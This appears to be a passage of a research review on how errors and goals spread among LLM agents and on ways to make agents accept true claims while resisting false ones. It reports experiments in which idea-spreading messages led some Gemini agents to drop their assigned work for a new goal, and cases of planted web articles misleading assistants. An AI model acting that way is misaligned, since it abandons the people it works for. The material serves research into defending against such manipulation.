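The spread of false beliefs includes at least three different harms. The evidence is strongest for shared errors, which appeared in the votes and debates among similar models. Agents can also pass a mistake to others that would not have made it themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 security incident involving OpenAI agents and the AI platform Hugging Face. It describes agents that shared a mistaken belief about how their work would be scored and passed it on to newcomers in messages.

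Experiments give strong evidence that one source can plant a falsehood in a group, and there is at least one case outside the laboratory. Yu and colleagues cite news reports from March 2026 about paid services that had filled the web with promotional articles for a smart wristband that does not exist. Several AI assistants then recommended it. As far as the reports show, the articles misled each assistant directly, rather than one assistant misleading another. This fits the experiment, in which articles alone had almost as much effect as all the channels combined.

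Drift in values or goals would be more serious than drift in beliefs, because an agent with a new goal may use its abilities against the people it works for. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that ideas and goals could spread through teams of agents and along chains of brief encounters, even though the agents had started with other tasks or none. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones, such as a devotion to whales, but models differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 took up benign ideas but not openly harmful ones, while Gemini 3 Flash took up both. In some trials, Gemini agents abandoned their assigned work and acted on the new goal.

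The ideas also changed as agents retold them. One started as a message that AI agents owe their existence to American technology and should support American dominance. After several retellings, agents were reminding each other that they depended on Linux. The message still spread just as well, but it had lost its political content. Agents tended to drop whatever didn't fit their own instructions, which limits how far a harmful goal can spread unchanged unless they copy the text word for word.

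These experiments show that such drift is possible, but not that it is common. The researchers used an automated search to find starting messages that spread well, and judged most cases by what agents wrote in their memory files. Many infected agents wrote in the style of science fiction, so some may have been role-playing. The same search found no messages that spread well when they had to travel through a simulated social network instead of direct conversation. Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for self-spreading ideas on the real Moltbook and found several attempts, but none was very successful.

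## How can agents use true claims and resist false ones?

Robot B could avoid being misled by ignoring every message from A, but then it would have to search the kitchen itself. If it believed every message, it would save that work but adopt all of A's mistakes. A remedy for false beliefs therefore needs to be scored separately on cases where the partner is wrong and cases where the partner is right. The first score alone can't distinguish a model that judges claims better from one that just rejects more claims, true or false.

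### The cost of standing firm

Hussain and Nielbo measured both scores in their 23 open-weight models, using scripted peers who all gave the same answer:

- Resistance is the share of a model's correct answers that it keeps when its peers assert a wrong one.
- Receptivity is the share of its wrong answers that it gives up for the correct one when its peers assert that.

With no remedy, Hussain and Nielbo found that models' resistance to wrong peers averaged 75% on MMLU, 41% on GPQA and 18% on SimpleQA, while their receptivity to right ones averaged 60%, 70% and 94%. The more often models gave in to wrong peers on a benchmark, the more often they accepted right ones. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that wrong peers mislead models far more than right ones help them, but Hussain and Nielbo's averages don't show that imbalance.

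They then tested six remedies. Five of them require an immediate answer. Devil's Advocate adds a dissenting peer with a different wrong answer, Question Distillation condenses what the model reads, Empowered Persona gives the model a more independent character, and Reflection asks it to reconsider. Anchored Reconsideration, which the researchers wrote themselves, tells the model to change its answer only for a reason it can name. The sixth remedy lets the model reason in writing before it answers. The changes in percentage points were:

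| Remedy | MMLU resistance | MMLU receptivity | GPQA resistance | GPQA receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 |

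On a graph of resistance against receptivity, the first five remedies and the untreated models fall close to one downward line, which Hussain and Nielbo call a frontier. These remedies only move a model along that line, so making it more resistant also tends to make it less receptive. A model that must answer immediately has only its own answer and its peers' answer to compare. An instruction can make it generally favor one or the other, but can't make it favor whichever is right in a given case.

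Reasoning can help a model judge a claim if the model can work out the answer. In the 20 MMLU subjects where answers can be worked out, such as mathematics and physics, reasoning raised resistance to false claims from 71% to 78% and receptivity to true ones from 63% to 73%. In the 37 subjects that mostly test recall, it changed neither by much. GPQA questions can often be worked out, but these models got only 37% of them right, so their reasoning was unreliable. The researchers divided the subjects after noticing the general pattern, so the result needs to be confirmed on new questions.

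Signal detection theory provides a way to distinguish better judgment from greater stubbornness. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, applied it to seven models whose answers a user disputed. Let H be the share of cases where the model gives way to a user who is right, and F the share where it gives way to a user who is wrong. Then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F), and bias = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

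where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Higher sensitivity means that the model separates right challenges from wrong ones better, and higher bias means that it is more reluctant to give way to either.

We can roughly estimate sensitivity and bias from Hussain and Nielbo's averages, using receptivity as H and one minus resistance as F. On MMLU, Reflection raises bias from 0.21 to 0.54 and slightly lowers sensitivity, from 0.91 to 0.80. In the subjects where Reasoning helped, it raises sensitivity from 0.87 to 1.37 and leaves bias almost unchanged.

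Basta and colleagues also tested telling the models to revise an answer only on evidence they could verify. This made one of the seven models better at telling right challenges from wrong ones, and otherwise mainly changed how readily the models gave way. Citations that the models could not look up made five of them more willing to give way and four of them worse at telling right challenges from wrong ones.

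### Checking against the world

Hussain and Nielbo expect that a search or another tool would help where a model's own reasoning fails, but they did not test this. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a related check in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*. Two agents sat on opposite sides of a simulated table and had to put objects into the correct bins. Each could reach only part of the table and had only some of the clues (for example, that two objects belonged in the same row).

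The researchers trained small open models for four settings. Agents could volunteer clues and ask for them, only volunteer them, only ask (and answer when asked), or do neither. In half of the tests, a verifier screened their actions. At each step an agent proposed four actions, and the software carried out the first that passed. It rejected impossible moves, messages that repeated a known clue, and placements that contradicted what followed from the agent's clues. The success rates for Llama-3.1-8B were:

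| Agents could | Written reasoning, no verifier | Written reasoning, verifier | No written reasoning, no verifier | No written reasoning, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer and ask | 59% | 89% | 27% | 53% |
| Only ask | 57% | 83% | 34% | 52% |
| Only volunteer | 37% | 65% | 26% | 40% |
| Do neither | 38% | 54% | 85% | 94% |

The verifier helped in every setting. Asking usually worked better than volunteering, because agents that could only volunteer clues repeated known ones in 79% of their messages. Pairs also did worse when their abilities didn't match. A pair with one agent that could only volunteer clues and one that could only ask succeeded in 41% of games, even with the verifier.

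The most successful agents tried placements until the game accepted one, without talking or reasoning in writing. Similarly, the silent household robots kept working while the talking pairs stopped early. Trial and error works well when a wrong move does little harm. Thirty people who played the game with the agents succeeded about as often with the silent one as with the one that could both volunteer information and ask questions, but they found the silent one more confusing.

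The verifier's success is limited evidence about how agents handle false claims, for two reasons. The verifier worked out the consequences of the clues, so it did some of the agents' reasoning for them. And agents with both abilities gave a wrong reply to a request in only 0.04% of steps, so they had few false claims to resist.

A second experiment by Basta and colleagues did include false claims. Customer-support agents were allowed to change an account only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models never broke this rule under pressure, including some that readily gave up correct answers to factual questions. So a model that is easily talked out of an answer may still be reliable when it can check claims against a trustworthy report.

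*Under the Influence* (2026) proposes keeping an adviser's arguments away from the agent that acts. It uses three queries, each in a separate context. One extracts the recommended action, another estimates how good the resulting situation would be, and a third chooses an action for comparison. Batra and colleagues found that peers often sway a model before it writes any reasoning, which is one reason to favor this design.

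### Adding a dissenter

In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment, one correct juror greatly reduced the influence of a mistaken group. When one of the three jurors argued for the right answer, Llama-3.1-8B's switch rate fell from 76% to 5% with the jury in a user turn, from 98% to about 25% in Llama's own turns, and from 98% to 44% in a tool result. A dissenter that stated the right answer without arguing for it had 80% to 90% of the effect.

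The best of five defensive prompts was much less dependable than the dissenter. It cut the switch rate by 65 points against the attack it was written for, but by only 28 points when the jury made a bare assertion and 14 when there was no jury. When the researchers stopped supplying the start of Llama's answer, the prompt had almost no effect, whereas the dissenter still worked.

A developer who doesn't already know the answer can't ensure that the dissenter is right, and disagreement alone didn't reliably protect correct answers in Hussain and Nielbo's study. A correct dissenter lowered the switch rate, but with Devil's Advocate, whose dissenter is wrong, 14 of the 23 models kept fewer correct answers than before.

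Kumarappan and Mujoo's dissenter also always supported an answer that Llama had been confident of alone. It may have helped because it agreed with Llama. If so, a dissenter that shared the listener's mistake would make that mistake harder to correct. The experiment can't rule this out, since it included no questions that Llama got wrong alone. An added agent is more useful if it has its own evidence or at least comes from a different model family.

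Agents can also learn from experience which peers to trust. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), agents used the history of an interaction to decide which peer was reliable before they answered. Their accuracy dropped sharply when they picked the wrong peer, so a record of past reliability helps only while it still predicts who is right.

### Friction

Two agents can question their own assumptions without a third. Researchers use "friction" for the resistance a listener meets when fitting a new claim into its existing beliefs. A friction intervention uses this conflict to prompt the speakers to pause and re-examine an assumption instead of just accepting it.

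Obiso, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue*, define friction as one minus the alignment between a claim and the listener's beliefs. In the simplest version, leaving supporting evidence aside,

friction = 1 − (open possibilities in which the claim is true) / (all the listener's open possibilities).

Suppose robot B is considering ten possible places for the apple, seven in the bedroom and three in the kitchen. "The apple is in the kitchen" rules out seven of them, so its friction is 0.7. "The apple is on the kitchen table" fits only one, so its friction is 0.9. Friction doesn't account for A's reliability, so a high value means that a claim is worth discussing, not that it is probably false.

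In Obiso and colleagues' model, claims start as open questions, become supported by evidence, and count as facts once friction is near zero. They tested a version of the model on four groups of people who had used a balance to work out the weights of five blocks. For three of the groups, the model predicted the quietest member's final beliefs to within about 3 grams. This is weak support, because every group ended with the same five weights, and they had fitted the last step of the prediction to those weights.

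In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) added an intervention agent to groups of simulated collaborators. One task used the same blocks. In the other, the group saw cards such as A, D, 4 and 7 and had to decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, but people often choose the 4. In an example from the short version, *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (2026), the intervention agent asks, "Does checking the 4 really reveal something crucial about vowels?"

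The researchers trained Llama-3-8B for this role in six ways, one of which they had designed for friction. They also ran a version in which the collaborators had instructions to acknowledge the interventions but not to act on them. "Best other" in the table is the best of the other five methods on each measure:

| | Friction training | Best other | Friction training, suggestions ignored | Best other, suggestions ignored |
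|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card task: correct solutions | 49% | 42% | 53% | 47% |
| Card task: common ground, as a share of the maximum | 20.1% | 21.0% | 19.6% | 20.1% |
| Block task: propositions agreed on | 5.1 | 5.7 | 8.3 | 5.8 |
| Block task: agreed propositions that were false | 7.1% | 7.0% | 7.8% | 6.2% |

Friction training produced more correct solutions to the card task, but usually no more common ground. With the method that led groups to agree on the most block weights in the ordinary version (5.7), 16.6% of what they agreed on was false, more than twice the share with friction training.

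Oddly, the groups with friction training did better when their members were not supposed to act on the suggestions. Perhaps having to respond to a question made them reconsider, whatever the question proposed, or perhaps the extra instruction changed their behavior in some other way. All the groups in the comparison had an intervention agent, so the results show which training worked best, but not how much having such an agent helps a group. A question about the 4 is also a strong hint, which an agent that shared the group's mistake could not give.

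Agents can question one another without a separate intervention agent. In *Beyond Answer Sharing*, Bao, Du and colleagues (2026) had each agent in a debate send another agent individual advice, such as an objection or a question, before the recipient revised its answer. Across three sets of questions, this raised accuracy with Qwen3-30B-A3B by an average of 3.6 percentage points over ordinary debate.

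### Recording beliefs and how open they are to change

An agent can also keep an explicit record of what it believes. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, gave agents a "belief box", a list in the prompt of statements with strengths from 1 to 5. An argument changes a strength according to

new strength = old strength + openness × force of the argument,

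where openness runs from 0 to 1. If robot B believes "the apple is in the bedroom" with strength 4, and A's argument has a force of −3, an openness of 0.5 lowers the strength to 2.5. In the experiments, though, the software did not do this calculation. The prompt gave the agent one of five levels of open-mindedness, and the agent judged its own new strength.

More open-minded agents changed their beliefs more often, as intended. On questions of professional ethics, they switched more often both from the better-supported view to the worse one and from the worse view to the better one. Like the prompts on Hussain and Nielbo's frontier, open-mindedness therefore makes an agent easier to persuade in either direction without making it a better judge of arguments.

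The record also lets a developer see when a belief changed, and it can remain after the software shortens the transcript. But a strength of 4, like a bare report that a door is open 70% of the time, doesn't show how much evidence supports the belief.

### Training for both

Training can make a model better at both accepting true claims and resisting false ones. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models discuss trivia questions and recorded several possible replies at each turn, creating a tree of alternative conversations. Each reply scored a point if its answer was correct, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies, using equal numbers of cases where the model should resist persuasion and cases where it should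 accept it.

They compared this balanced training with training on only one kind of case. For Llama 3.1 70B, the shares of correct answers on new conversations were:

| Training | Partner argues for a wrong answer | Partner argues for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 55% | 62% |
| Resisting only | 51% | 14% |
| Accepting only | 42% | 66% |
| Both | 80% | 69% |

Training only to resist almost destroyed the largest model's ability to accept corrections. It also didn't help that model resist wrong partners, though it did help the two smaller models. Balanced training improved both abilities in the Llama models. In Mistral-7B, it doubled the score for accepting corrections but lowered the score for resisting wrong partners by 6 points.

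Balanced training also made the 70B model a better partner. Without it, a team of the 70B model and an untrained 8B model was 8.7 points less accurate on trivia when the stronger model answered first than when the weaker one did, because the weaker model then had the first chance to influence the stronger one. After training, this difference mostly disappeared, and the team's average accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.2%. The order also mattered less on commonsense questions, but the best result did not improve.

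The trained models decided whether to switch answers mainly by comparing how plausible the two answers seemed to them. The probabilities the 8B model assigned to its own answer and to its partner's answer predicted about 96% of its decisions to switch or stay, while the partner's apparent confidence had no significant effect. This rule works well for trivia, where a model often recognizes the right answer when it sees it, but Robot B has no such knowledge of the kitchen table. A model that relied too heavily on this rule might reject a true report because it was surprising.

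Two methods train models for debate more directly. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains one model both to solve problems and to choose between conflicting answers. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) pairs an agent with a partner that learns to mislead it. The second method could produce the same overcorrection as resist-only training unless the agent also trains with reliable partners.

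### What robot A should write

Robot A can make its claims easier to use well by giving B what it needs to judge them. Instead of "the apple is on the kitchen table", it could write:

"The apple is on the kitchen table, under the window. I saw it through my own camera at 10:42. My camera identifies fruit correctly about nine times in ten."

If B was 70% sure that the apple was in the bedroom, Bayes' rule now makes the kitchen 79% likely. If B also thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has moved the apple since 10:42, the chance of finding it on the table is about 71%. The second sentence of A's message shows B that A is not repeating something B said earlier. The last sentence gives the reliability of A's evidence rather than A's overall confidence, which keeps B from double counting.

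Experiments support some parts of this message better than others:

- The claim: in VanderHoeven and colleagues' building task, it mattered more reliably that a message was true than that it was clear.
- The source: Sun and colleagues' instruction to give the source of each claim may have helped their pairs, but the evidence is weak. A source that B can't check, like the citations in Basta and colleagues' tests, may only make it more credulous.
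- The time: none of these experiments tested it. The case for including it is that apples move.
- The reliability: models do respond to a stated accuracy, but Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that B may still overreact to a claim that contradicts its own.

Nobody has tested the whole message against the short one. The best-supported step is for B to look at the table after reading A's message, and to tell A if the apple isn't there.
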